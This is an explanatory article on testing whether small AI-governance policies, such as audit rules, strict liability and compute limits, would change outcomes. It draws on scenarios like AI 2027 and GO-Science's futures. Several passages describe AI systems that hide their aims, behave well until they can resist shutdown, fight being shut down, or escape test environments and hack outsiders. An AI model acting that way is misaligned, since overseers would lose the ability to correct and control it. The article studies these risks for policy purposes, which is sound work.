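# Marginal policy analysis for AI governance: when would a small policy change the outcome?

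## The question and where it comes from

Marginal policy analysis is a method for judging small measures in AI governance. One such measure would be a rule requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to let an outside auditor check their safety claims. A company that claims its new model will not help with cyberattacks would have to show the auditor the tests it bases that claim on. People can support this rule because they expect it to somewhat improve the odds that advanced AI arrives safely, without believing it would be enough to ensure that. A policy with this modest aim is a marginal policy, whereas a grand plan is meant to solve the whole problem by itself.

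The audit rule would clearly produce audits and reports, and probably more careful wording in company announcements. It is much harder to tell whether the rule would change the outcome of AI development. A company might receive a critical report and release its model anyway because a competitor is two months behind. It might instead delay the release, fix the fault and avoid a disaster. Both seem plausible, and a general argument for or against audits does not settle which would happen.

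### A test in five steps

Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way of working through such cases in October 2025, in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The AI Futures Project is a research group that writes long, dated scenarios about AI, among them the forecast AI 2027 and *AI 2040* (July 2026), which its authors offer as a recommendation and not a prediction. The footnote is only a few sentences long. As a procedure it runs like this:

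1. Describe the default future, the course of events to expect if nobody adopts the policy.
2. Insert the policy and work out what follows from it.
3. Check whether the final outcome is different.
4. If it is not, look for a future in which the policy does change the outcome.
5. Ask how likely that future is, and how much of the default had to change to reach it.

In one default future, two developers are close together. The leading company's newest model behaves suspiciously in tests, but the managers fear that any delay would let the other company take the lead, so they have the model work on building its successor. Adding the audit rule would not change this outcome. The auditor would report that the company's safety claims do not hold up, and the managers would publish a reply, promise improvements and carry on, since the rule requires only that they undergo an audit.

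In the fourth step, the analyst changes the default scenario until the policy matters. The audit would matter if a regulator could hold back a model because of a bad report, and if the second company were a year behind instead of two months, so that the leader would lose little by waiting. A future that ends differently with the policy than without it is called a pivotal scenario, and its other differences from the default are called departures. Here the departures are the regulator's power and the longer lead. Turner and Kokotajlo's last question is about the size of these departures: how far did the analyst have to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" before the policy made a difference? Two departures of this size are a fair amount to require for an audit rule. They may still be likely enough to make the rule worth having, and that is the specific claim its supporters now have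 to argue for.

They could write the power to hold back a model into the rule. That would remove one departure, but it would make the policy different, larger and probably harder to pass. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) sketches a policy of this stronger kind. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government would require every company to stay under a ceiling. People may call both schemes "auditing", so the second step of the test requires the analyst to specify which one is meant.

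### What counts as a change in the outcome

The third step is a counterfactual comparison of two courses of events that differ only in the policy and its effects. Comparing conditions before and after the policy is not a substitute. If a developer's safety record improves in the year after an audit law, the law may have caused the improvement, or the company may have changed its habits after a frightening accident. For a policy that does not exist yet, the analyst has to imagine both courses of events, and the comparison can be no better than the analyst's account of the default.

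The comparison also depends on distinguishing outcomes from intermediate effects. An outcome is the final result that the analyst cares about, while intermediate effects, such as more tests or more reports, happen on the way there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit new models to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The requirement would lead to more evaluations in any case, but the outcome would change only if somebody acted on the findings.

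Kokotajlo has made a similar judgement about a law in his own group's scenario, *AI 2040*, which includes an AI transparency act in 2027. In an August 2026 interview for the Lawfare podcast, he agreed that the act matters but added that it "doesn't really change the situation", because the race between developers goes on. Intermediate effects still matter, because a policy can change the outcome only through them, and an analyst who finds none can stop early.

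The answer may depend largely on which outcome the analyst picks. In the same interview, Kokotajlo ranked five dangers of building superintelligence, by which he means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. He put loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. An audit of a model's answers about dangerous viruses might do a lot to reduce the danger from terrorists but nothing to prevent loss of control.

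Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. In Kokotajlo's account of how it could happen, companies hand AI research over to their own models. Each model then builds and trains the next, faster each time, and the developers have to trust that every generation has passed on the aims they wanted. If one generation fails to do so, later systems may behave well while people can still shut them down, and stop behaving well once they have enough power of their own. He thinks this is the most likely result of continuing on the present course. He also grants that others put the chance nearer 10 per cent, which he considers frightening enough. An analyst can use the test without sharing his estimate, but the estimate affects how large a part this danger plays in the default future, and so which marginal policies look relevant.

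The other recurring idea in this literature is the race. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), a guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes one version in which private companies compete to build superintelligence first, the leading company does not worry about whether its systems share human aims, and the government has at most very limited oversight. A second race, between the United States and China, runs alongside it. A race matters for marginal policies because it gives companies an excuse to continue whatever an auditor finds: stopping would only let a less careful competitor win. A small policy that does not remove this excuse will often have real intermediate effects without changing the outcome.

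Marginal policy analysis, which compares a world with a certain policy to a world without it, is easy to confuse with marginal risk, a different term in AI governance. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to what its competitors' models already pose.

### Scenario scrutiny

Turner and Kokotajlo's footnote adds to a broader practice they call scenario scrutiny, in which the proponent of a policy tries to describe a plausible, concrete future where the policy makes the world better. They think many proposals fail at this stage, and that the points where the proponent gets stuck show what is wrong with the proposal.

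Some proposals have no content yet. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI may find, when they try to write the scenario, that they have no idea who would build what, or where. Many others end too early, with the United States beating China to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the winner would then do with a lead of perhaps one year. Retraining programmes for displaced workers assume that AI will leave people other jobs to move into, as earlier machines did. If AI can do all knowledge work, and its next task is to solve robotics, the scenario's writer has to name those jobs and estimate how many there would be.

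The authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in the story, but then noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and this changed what they thought governments should do now.

The writing proceeds by asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. Here, equilibrium means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Asking these questions about the audit rule reveals a possible problem. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, they will look for lenient ones.

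A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that governments do not behave like this, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and his reversals on export controls. The reply was that the question serves as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor goes against its own incentives, that counts against the plan, though its author may be able to explain why the actor will do so. Another reader complained that scenarios rest on an unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce. This seems to me the same gap as in the audit example, where the outcome depended on whether anybody could act on a bad report.

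Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge that scenario scrutiny suits grand plans best. Anyone who proposes a grand plan claims that it deals with the hard problems, and there is strong reason to doubt that claim if nobody can write a plausible story in which it does. A supporter of a marginal policy doesn't claim this and can fairly say that the policy handles one part of the problem, within a larger package. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo likewise recommended the practice more for ambitious visions of how to handle AI than for the text of particular bills.

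One reason to still apply the method to marginal policies is consistency. Turner and Kokotajlo suspect that many people expect a race and AI systems with the wrong aims, yet recommend measures, such as legal liability for AI companies, that would do little in that future. Writing the scenario makes this mismatch visible. It also makes disagreements more useful, because a supporter who mainly worries about criminal misuse can say so, and the two sides can then discuss which future is more likely.

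When Marsh traced the effects of near-term US policies, he found several that could either help or hurt. Highly secure data centres, for example, would make it harder for foreign states to steal AI models, but they might also hide a dangerous acceleration of AI research. A pivotal scenario can therefore count against a policy, so analysts need to look for harmful scenarios as well as favourable ones. Marsh was comfortable with two specific proposals, a congressional committee on advanced AI and a set of measures for tracking and restricting the use of AI chips. He was unsure about a longer list of others.

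Turner and Kokotajlo treat a plausible scenario in which the policy does good as a minimum requirement, not as proof that the policy is good overall. They compare it to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but may still hire another firm. In the audit example, a scenario in which an auditor prevents a disaster does not establish what audits would cost, or whether a favourable report might make a government complacent in another scenario.

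The other limit is that a marginal policy does not fail the test just because it leaves the default outcome unchanged, since its supporters only promised to improve the odds. The default future may also be fairly unlikely, even if it is the analyst's best guess, because the future is hard to predict. If the analyst gives it a probability of 30 per cent, the first three steps have examined less than a third of what might happen, and the policy could still help in the rest. The next steps in the footnote are therefore to look for other futures in which the policy would matter and to judge how likely they are, because almost any policy would matter in some contrived future.

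### Related methods

Scenario planning explores a range of futures so that an organisation can prepare for several of them, whereas scenario scrutiny tests and strengthens one plan. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), is an example of scenario planning. It combines six critical uncertainties into five futures and leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can try out policies against them. Kokotajlo considers wargaming stricter than either method because it gives somebody the job of breaking the plan. Similarly, *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, proposes that testers attack AI laws the way security testers attack AI models.

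Nearcasting is closest to the first step of the test. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky noted that many actions would help under one theory of how AI will develop and do harm under another. He proposed asking the strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, which estimates who would win an election if it took place today, an easier task than predicting the real one. An analyst can build a default future the same way, starting with today's companies, laws and training methods and changing one of them only when there is a reason to.

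## Describing the default future

A description of the default future needs enough detail for the analyst to add the policy and see who would react to it, when and why. "AI keeps improving and the companies keep racing" is too vague, because the analyst can't tell whether an audit rule would prevent a disaster in that future or make no difference.

### What a default has to contain

A description of the default future needs to include the relevant actors. For the audit rule, these are the leading developers, the auditors, the regulator who receives their reports, and any foreign developer close enough to affect the outcome. An analyst who describes only American companies may conclude that the rule gives them time for safety work, when a Chinese competitor would use that time to overtake them.

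Each actor also needs a plausible reason for what it does. A company might plausibly ignore a bad audit report because its competitor is only two months behind. If a regulator ignores the same report, the description needs to explain why, such as a lack of staff or legal power. The AI Futures Project adds that actors may be unable to coordinate, know too little, or not have considered every option.

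A description of the default future also needs a timetable of what AI systems will be able to do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. GO-Science gives METR's figure for February 2026 as 12 hours, and warns that it doesn't directly measure performance on broader, messier work. A default based on this figure alone would leave out dates that matter for many policies. For example, models might be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus years before or years after they can run an AI laboratory.

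The default should include laws already in force and laws the analyst expects to pass. If a state already makes developers publish their safety tests, the audit rule adds only the independent check. The analyst should also say how far companies comply with the existing law, since a rule that duplicates a widely ignored law may still have an effect.

The default must also show when it becomes too late for the policy to affect the outcome. In a loss-of-control scenario, this might be the month in which AI systems become able to resist a shutdown. Even a well-drafted audit law would be useless if it took effect a year later. Other outcomes have no single cutoff. The risk of a terrorist attack recurs every year, so a late law would still reduce it in the remaining years.

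### The baseline in ordinary regulation

American regulators have long had to describe the default future for much less dramatic policies. Circular A-4 is the guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of a regulation. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but the president ordered its return in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and OMB reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

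The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that the 2003 circular and its draft replacement both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation. Both also tell agencies to consider how the market will evolve, what other regulations will change, how well companies will comply, and which outside factors might alter the costs and benefits.

Conditions change even without a new law, so the years before a law are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Suppose outside auditors examine two of every ten new frontier models in the year before an audit law, and eight of every ten in the year after. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the six additional audits to the law. But if insurers had also started to demand audits, and five of the ten models would have been audited anyway, then the law caused only three of the audits.

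Comparing outcomes before and after a law can also understate the law's effect, and often will when the technology is improving quickly. Suppose serious accidents rise from four to six in the year after a law passes. The law looks like a failure, but if more powerful models would have caused nine accidents without it, it prevented three.

"Without the policy" can be ambiguous. Congress might pass a law requiring audits and leave an agency to write the standard that auditors apply. The default includes the law if the analyst is judging only the standard, but excludes both the law and the standard if the analyst is judging the whole scheme. Federal agencies face this choice whenever they write a rule to carry out a statute, and the 2023 draft recommended a baseline that includes the statute in some cases.

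### How published defaults are built

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, tells one story almost month by month. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI models to speed up its own research, building each new model faster than the last. China concentrates its AI effort around a company called DeepCent and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain is using its Agent-4 system to do AI research 50 times faster, without being sure that Agent-4 shares the company's aims. DeepCent is two months behind. The story then splits depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

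The plot depends on three large assumptions: AI can speed up AI research enormously, the Chinese developer stays close, and training fails to give the models the aims their developers intended, without the failure being obvious. An analyst who rejects any of these needs a different default.

The month-by-month form suits the test well because the author has to say what every actor is doing at each stage. But it hides how confident the author is. The AI Futures Project concedes that nobody can comfortably write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story. Readers also can't see which details the ending depends on, and may argue about ones that don't affect it.

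The main story of *AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, not a default future. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Adding an audit rule to this story would therefore test the rule in a world where the two governments have already dealt with much of the race. For most small policies, the relevant default is the future without their action, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030.

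GO-Science took a third approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It started from six important and very uncertain factors, each with a scale from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in developing it, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well nations cooperate.

The method dates from a 2023 set of scenarios built on five uncertainties. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science made worker displacement a separate uncertainty, rewrote every scenario, and added a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

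The table below summarises the five futures. Its last column adds a judgement, not taken from GO-Science, about a rule requiring American developers to submit their safety claims to an outside auditor.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Security and politics | Work for the audit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows; AI does many digital tasks but struggles with open-ended ones | Defences mostly keep pace with attacks | Little, because there are few severe harms to prevent |
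| Open Frontier | Similar abilities, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier | Attacks outpace defences; Chinese systems dominate outside the US and Europe | Limited, because many dangerous systems lie beyond its reach |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, with people still involved | Allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm compliance | Considerable, because auditors could do some of the checking |
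| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, and two US companies dominate | Systems are generally safe, but unemployment is high | Little, because the main harm is economic |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The leading system hides its aims, and developers neglect safety in an arms race | Large if auditors see through the deception and somebody acts, otherwise none |

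The scenarios leave out only British policy, and other governments still act in them. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, and China has nationalised its AI sector.

Scenarios that leave out all British policy omit more than the no-action baseline, which omits only the regulation under study. An official testing one new British measure therefore has to add the country's existing AI laws back into each scenario. Otherwise the official will attribute to the new measure effects that those laws already have.

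### The same policy in two defaults

The best-known alternative to AI 2027 is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Before a better model can change a hospital or a factory, people have to turn it into useful products and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. This is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give AI systems enough power to escape human control.

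The effect of legal liability for AI companies depends heavily on which of these defaults we assume. The AI Futures Project argues that in the AI 2027 scenario, liability may prevent some risky public releases early on but does not affect OpenBrain's decision about whether to shut down Agent-4. Shutting it down would give DeepCent the lead, and if OpenBrain continues and loses control, there may be no court left to award damages. In the normal-technology default, courts keep working and harms come one at a time, so a company that pays damages for each has good reason to make its next product safer.

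Retraining displaced workers helps more if AI spreads slowly and leaves many tasks to people. Rules for particular industries, such as tests of medical AI before hospitals buy it, matter much more if the default future is one where AI is a normal technology and most of the danger comes from the use of AI products.

In AI 2027, the small policies that could make the most difference are those that change what happens inside the companies before the autumn of 2027. Better security could prevent the theft of OpenBrain's model and lengthen the company's lead. Legal protection for whistleblowers could let an employee tell the government what tests of Agent-4 have shown. An audit rule would have to cover models that the company uses only internally. If it covered only public releases, it could work as planned and still miss the central event of the scenario, because any damage Agent-4 does happens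 before the public can use it.

A few measures may help in both futures. Narayanan and Kapoor include mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers among them. They also identify measures, such as increasing competition and openly releasing models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The choice of default can therefore determine whether a policy is judged useful or harmful.

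People who disagree about a small policy may really disagree about how fast AI can improve itself and whether better models quickly give anyone or anything more power in the world.

### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 makes predictions precise enough to check, and its authors have graded those for 2025. They found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the decision over Agent-4, which the story places 30 months after publication, would come after about 46 months, in early 2029.

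The group's later work also points to later dates. The 2030 date in *AI 2040* shows what the group considered a reasonable default by July 2026, though it is not quite a forecast. Even in April 2025, when the group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, its median estimates were somewhat later.

The 65 per cent figure covers only the opening stretch of the story, where AI improves and companies spend more money. A supporter of the normal-technology view could have predicted much of that too, so the figure is weak evidence about whether AI will later speed up research fiftyfold or acquire aims of its own. The simple calculation for 2029 assumes that the gap between story and reality stays constant. If AI speeds up its own development more than it does in the story, reality could catch up, and if it does so less, the delay will grow.

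A wrong date doesn't by itself change the result of a policy test. If OpenBrain faces the same choice in 2029 instead of 2027, with DeepCent still two months behind, liability is still irrelevant, because that result depends on the order of events and the size of the lead.

The date of the decision matters a great deal for policies that take time to work. Suppose Congress passes an audit law in late 2026, and the agency needs two years to hire staff and write standards. The first serious audits would take place at the end of 2028, more than a year too late for a decision in the autumn of 2027 but just in time for one in early 2029. The analyst should record how long the policy takes to work and how far the date would have to move to change the verdict.

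A delay can also change the events in a scenario, because politics and industry don't slow down to match. By early 2029 the United States will have held another presidential election. China will have had more time to make its own advanced chips, a possibility the AI Futures Project lists among the questions scenario writers should consider. Adding two years to every date in AI 2027 would miss both changes, so a late default needs partial rewriting.

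### Three ways to get the default wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to let a first estimate govern all later ones. It is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), and the AI Futures Project calls it perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. An analyst who starts from AI 2027 may try a lead of three months instead of two, or move the crisis from autumn to spring, and feel that this covers the alternatives, even though every version still has two main companies and a secretive system inside one of them. People also tend to find a vividly written future more likely, which makes the first story even harder to set aside.

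Another common mistake is to forecast dramatic events but assume that politicians and voters will carry on as before. A reader of *AI 2040* raised a version of this objection. Presidential candidates in the story propose ever more dramatic measures on AI, but the reader found no future in which the US government takes over the AI companies. He thought a takeover would be politically attractive and legally possible, and pointed out that the United States had once banned alcohol.

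In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, dangerous incidents lead to better safety methods and international standards. In its Take-Off scenario, there are mass protests, but the arms race continues and people in charge dismiss the warnings. Either may be plausible, but the author has to explain why the public reaction succeeds in one and fails in the other. GO-Science says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it leads to government intervention, but its scenarios leave such intervention out.

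How much difference a marginal policy makes may depend on how lawmakers would react to a later accident. If a major accident in 2027 would lead Congress to require audits anyway, an audit law passed in 2026 brings them forward by a year or two, and its only value is what the auditors find during that time. If Congress would instead ban the most advanced models, the auditors may soon have nothing to examine.

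The third error is to include the policy in the default future against which it is measured. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Congress will pass the audit law. The analyst's most likely future then already includes the law, so adding it changes nothing and it appears worthless. The more likely a law is to pass, the more this error will understate its value.

The default should leave out the law being evaluated, even if its passage is nearly certain. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office's baseline for the federal budget largely assumes that current law continues and leaves out bills that Congress has only proposed, so it isn't meant as the best prediction of the actual budget. But a default for AI policy should still include other laws that are likely to pass, as well as substitutes for the excluded law, such as an audit law that California would adopt if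 Congress did nothing.

The 70 per cent chance that the law will pass anyway matters to someone deciding whether to campaign for it, because extra campaigning can change the outcome in at most 30 per cent of cases. The analyst can't use that figure to judge whether the law is good.

### Using several defaults

One way to handle this uncertainty is to test the policy against several default futures and give each a probability. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies should consider measuring costs and benefits against each baseline when more than one is reasonable and the choice would greatly affect the result. The case for using several baselines is stronger for AI because, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues, neither technical expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions.

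Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gives a 30 per cent probability to a fast race like AI 2027, 50 per cent to slower development with a few serious accidents, and 20 per cent to a future in which governments already supervise developers closely. The audit rule has no effect in the fast race. It lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points in the slower future and by five in the supervised one, where officials act on what auditors find. Weighted by the probability of each future, these effects are zero, one and one, so the rule lowers the overall chance of a disaster by two points. An analyst who considered only one future could have estimated the effect as low as zero (in the fast race) or as high as five points (in the supervised future).

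GO-Science deliberately gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, and recommends looking for policies that work across many futures. This guards against false precision, but counting the scenarios in which a policy works implicitly gives them equal weight. A policy that works in four of the five may still be a poor choice if the fifth is as likely as the other four combined, or contains nearly all of the danger. Readers can dispute rough weights that the analyst states openly more easily than equal weights left unstated.

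To assign probabilities, an analyst also needs futures that don't overlap. GO-Science says the real future will include elements of each of its scenarios and could move from one to another, so the analyst can't simply give each a percentage. GO-Science groups the scenarios into three paths, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply by 2030, and these would be easier to weight. The analyst could then divide each path according to whatever matters most to the policy, such as whether a regulator can hold back a model.

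The number of published scenarios that describe a future is a poor guide to how likely that future is. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers another five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a period of disappointing progress and falling investment) to an intelligence explosion. While writing them, the Centre gathered informal feedback from existing AI scenario projects, including AI 2027. Such exchanges probably improve the scenarios, but they also mean that similar futures in several publications are not independent evidence that such a future is likely.

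The weights should change as events unfold. GO-Science advises policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards. For the defaults in the example, they could track the size of the leading company's lead, how much AI research people still have to do themselves, and what regulators do after a bad test result. Preparing several defaults needn't take much longer than preparing a single detailed one, because each can be short. The AI Futures Project considers even a one-page scenario better than none.

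## Adding the policy and following its effects

Once the analyst has described the default future, they can add the policy and work out what changes. A law can affect the outcome only through people who respond to it, so a chain of events has to connect the vote in Congress to preventing the disaster.

### From a law to an outcome

For most marginal policies this chain has five links. A government adopts the policy, and the people it applies to obey it. Somebody then gains knowledge or an ability they would otherwise lack. As a result, somebody makes a different decision, which changes the outcome. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time.

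For this test, the analyst assumes that the policy passes but still has to decide which version. After companies lobby, an audit bill that started out covering every powerful model may end up covering only those on sale to the public.

The analyst judges whether companies will obey by asking who would gain from evading the rule and how they would do it. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its own model often gains by keeping quiet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. A company's lawyers have good reason to read that definition narrowly.

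New information also has to reach someone who will act on it. It helps to name that person and the decision that changes. For example, the head of the agency, who would have allowed the model's release in March, reads the audit and delays it until June. If the analyst can't write a sentence like that and believe it, the policy probably has no effect beyond producing the report.

Even if a policy changes a decision, it may not change the outcome. In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 does not share its aims and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) finds it plausible that such a capable system would not "go down without a fight", and so explores a different course of events. If that is right, an audit could persuade the managers to shut Agent-4 down and still come too late to prevent a loss of control.

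### Strict liability in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project illustrates the insertion step with strict liability. Under this rule, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. In its example, Congress imposes strict liability on frontier developers in 2026 and events otherwise follow AI 2027.

The early steps in the causal chain are fairly plausible. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's early model Agent-1 is good at hacking and could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The company assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. Under strict liability, OpenBrain might have to compensate victims if that assurance proved wrong, so its managers would have a reason to test the refusals more thoroughly and perhaps to delay a release.

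The chain fails in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The table shows what follows from each choice with the liability law added.

| What OpenBrain does | What follows | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using Agent-4, which turns out to share its aims | It stays ahead of DeepCent | Nothing, because there is no harm to pay for |
| Keeps using Agent-4, which turns out not to share its aims | It may lose control | Damages that perhaps no court will be left to award |
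| Shuts Agent-4 down | Its research slows and DeepCent takes the lead | Nothing, because stopping costs just as much as before |

The managers already have a much stronger reason than a lawsuit to avoid losing control of Agent-4, but they are considering taking the risk because they fear DeepCent, and the law does not reduce that fear. The AI Futures Project makes this point by noting that nobody would continue the story with "Thankfully, Congress passed a law in 2026".

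The example leaves out that a system a company uses only internally can still harm outsiders while the courts are working. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo on the Lawfare podcast, mentioned recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. If Agent-4 did something similar in the summer of 2027, the victims could sue, and the lawsuit might expose how the system behaves. But it would probably take years, and OpenBrain has only a few months to decide.

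The group concedes that liability may matter a great deal if the main threat is malicious use, such as attacks on hospitals, because courts would still exist to make the company pay. Even then, liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A pandemic could cause damages many times greater than the company's assets, but the prospect of owing that much deters the company no more than the prospect of owing just enough to bankrupt it. Supporters could add a requirement to carry insurance, although the analyst would then be testing a different policy.

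The group also accepts that liability can be defended as one part of a larger package, but supporters of liability still have to identify which part would change the decision over Agent-4. If that part is a treaty with China, the treaty should be credited with changing the decision, and the liability law with any attacks it prevents.

### The AI Transparency Act of 2027

The AI Transparency Act in *AI 2040* is a milder example. Congress passes it in 2027, when, according to a summary of the story by the AI education company SmarterX, AI systems do not yet improve themselves but the companies are getting closer to that point. Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that the act and the other incremental reforms in the story are good but not enough to change the situation.

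The chain breaks at the decision: people outside the companies presumably learn more about what is going on inside them, but the race continues.

The plan the authors recommend for later in the story also relies on transparency, but of a far more demanding kind. In a supplement, the AI Futures Project considers who should see the companies' algorithmic secrets, who should have real-time access to data centres, and who should know about current experiments and how soon. Kokotajlo describes new research data centres where inspectors from the United States, China and other countries make sure that the operators log and publish their activity. Unlike a domestic disclosure law, this would let each government check that the other was not secretly racing, which would give it less reason to race itself.

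The Transparency Act's failure should not be treated as a finding, because the authors wrote a story in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Frazier that he possibly regretted this. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come earlier, because the United States is more likely to get a deal if it has already started putting a good version of that deal into practice at home. The group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a guide to the plan for business executives.

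Frazier also described the next administration building on the act after the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo went along with this, though he stressed that the group was not confident about how the politics would go. An act that changes no company's behaviour in 2027 might therefore make a stronger law easier to pass in 2029. An analyst who looks only at the companies would miss this effect.

### What the authors still want

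The authors of *AI 2040* also have a wishlist of incremental policies that they would like governments to adopt soon. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, list several of them:

- limits on how much computing power companies may use for research
- either enforcing export controls or repealing them
- tracking AI chips
- protecting whistleblowers
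- building up the government's own capacity in AI

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project also praises narrowing the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public. The odd-looking choice between enforcing export controls and repealing them presumably reflects the view that badly enforced controls anger China without slowing it down much.

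Testing a single item can take a lot of work, as the limit on computing power shows. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. If OpenBrain currently uses 60 per cent for research, the rule would cut its research computing to a third. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that a tenfold cut would make research roughly three times slower. By the same relationship, a threefold cut would reduce research speed to about 60 per cent of its current level, and a year's progress would take around 20 months.

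This effect is substantial, so the analyst asks what happens next. OpenBrain keeps buying chips, and once it has three times as many, 20 per cent of its computing power equals 60 per cent of what it had before. It could also set up a subsidiary, call it a customer, and rent it thousands of copies of its best model to do AI research. The rule would need a definition of "customer" that excludes this arrangement, and inspectors able to recognise it.

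DeepCent might also use the delay to catch up. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows Chinese progress. If so, the rule gives both countries more time. But if he is wrong, OpenBrain could lose its two-month lead well before its 20 months are over. Its managers would then be under more pressure to take risks with Agent-4, and the policy could make the outcome worse.

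Such measures are unlikely to change the situation by themselves, but they may be all that governments manage without a larger deal. The authors put the chance of their main plan, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 per cent, which leaves at least an 80 per cent chance of no such deal. Chip tracking and government expertise could also be useful if a deal does come, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can hardly prove that it is keeping to a limit on their use.

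A weak policy may also lead to a stronger one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that worse-executed versions of the main plan "can bootstrap into better ones", in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Although he was not discussing the wishlist, a weak chip-tracking law might well develop the same way as officials gain experience and close loopholes. But the law might also convince voters that the government has dealt with the problem. A supporter who relies on the law improving should explain why this second outcome is less likely.

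### Why the outcome may stay the same

When a policy leaves the outcome unchanged, the reason matters because it determines what the policy's supporters can do about it.

Some policies act on a different problem from the one that decides the outcome. A retraining programme may help many people who lose their jobs to AI, but it does not affect whether OpenBrain can control Agent-4, and redrafting it will not change that. To show that the programme matters to the outcome, its supporters would have to argue that unemployment is the outcome the analyst should care about, or that the default future is wrong about loss of control.

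Other policies would work if they took effect sooner. A court might award damages in 2031 for an accident in 2027, long after companies made the decisions that the threat of damages was meant to influence. If Congress acted in time, it could bring the effect forward by requiring companies to show that a model is safe before they start using it internally.

Actors may also work around a policy, as OpenBrain does with its subsidiary. Better drafting can help, but each new version needs the same scrutiny. For example, if the law is redrafted to count all AI research as research, no matter who pays for it, OpenBrain may move some of the work abroad.

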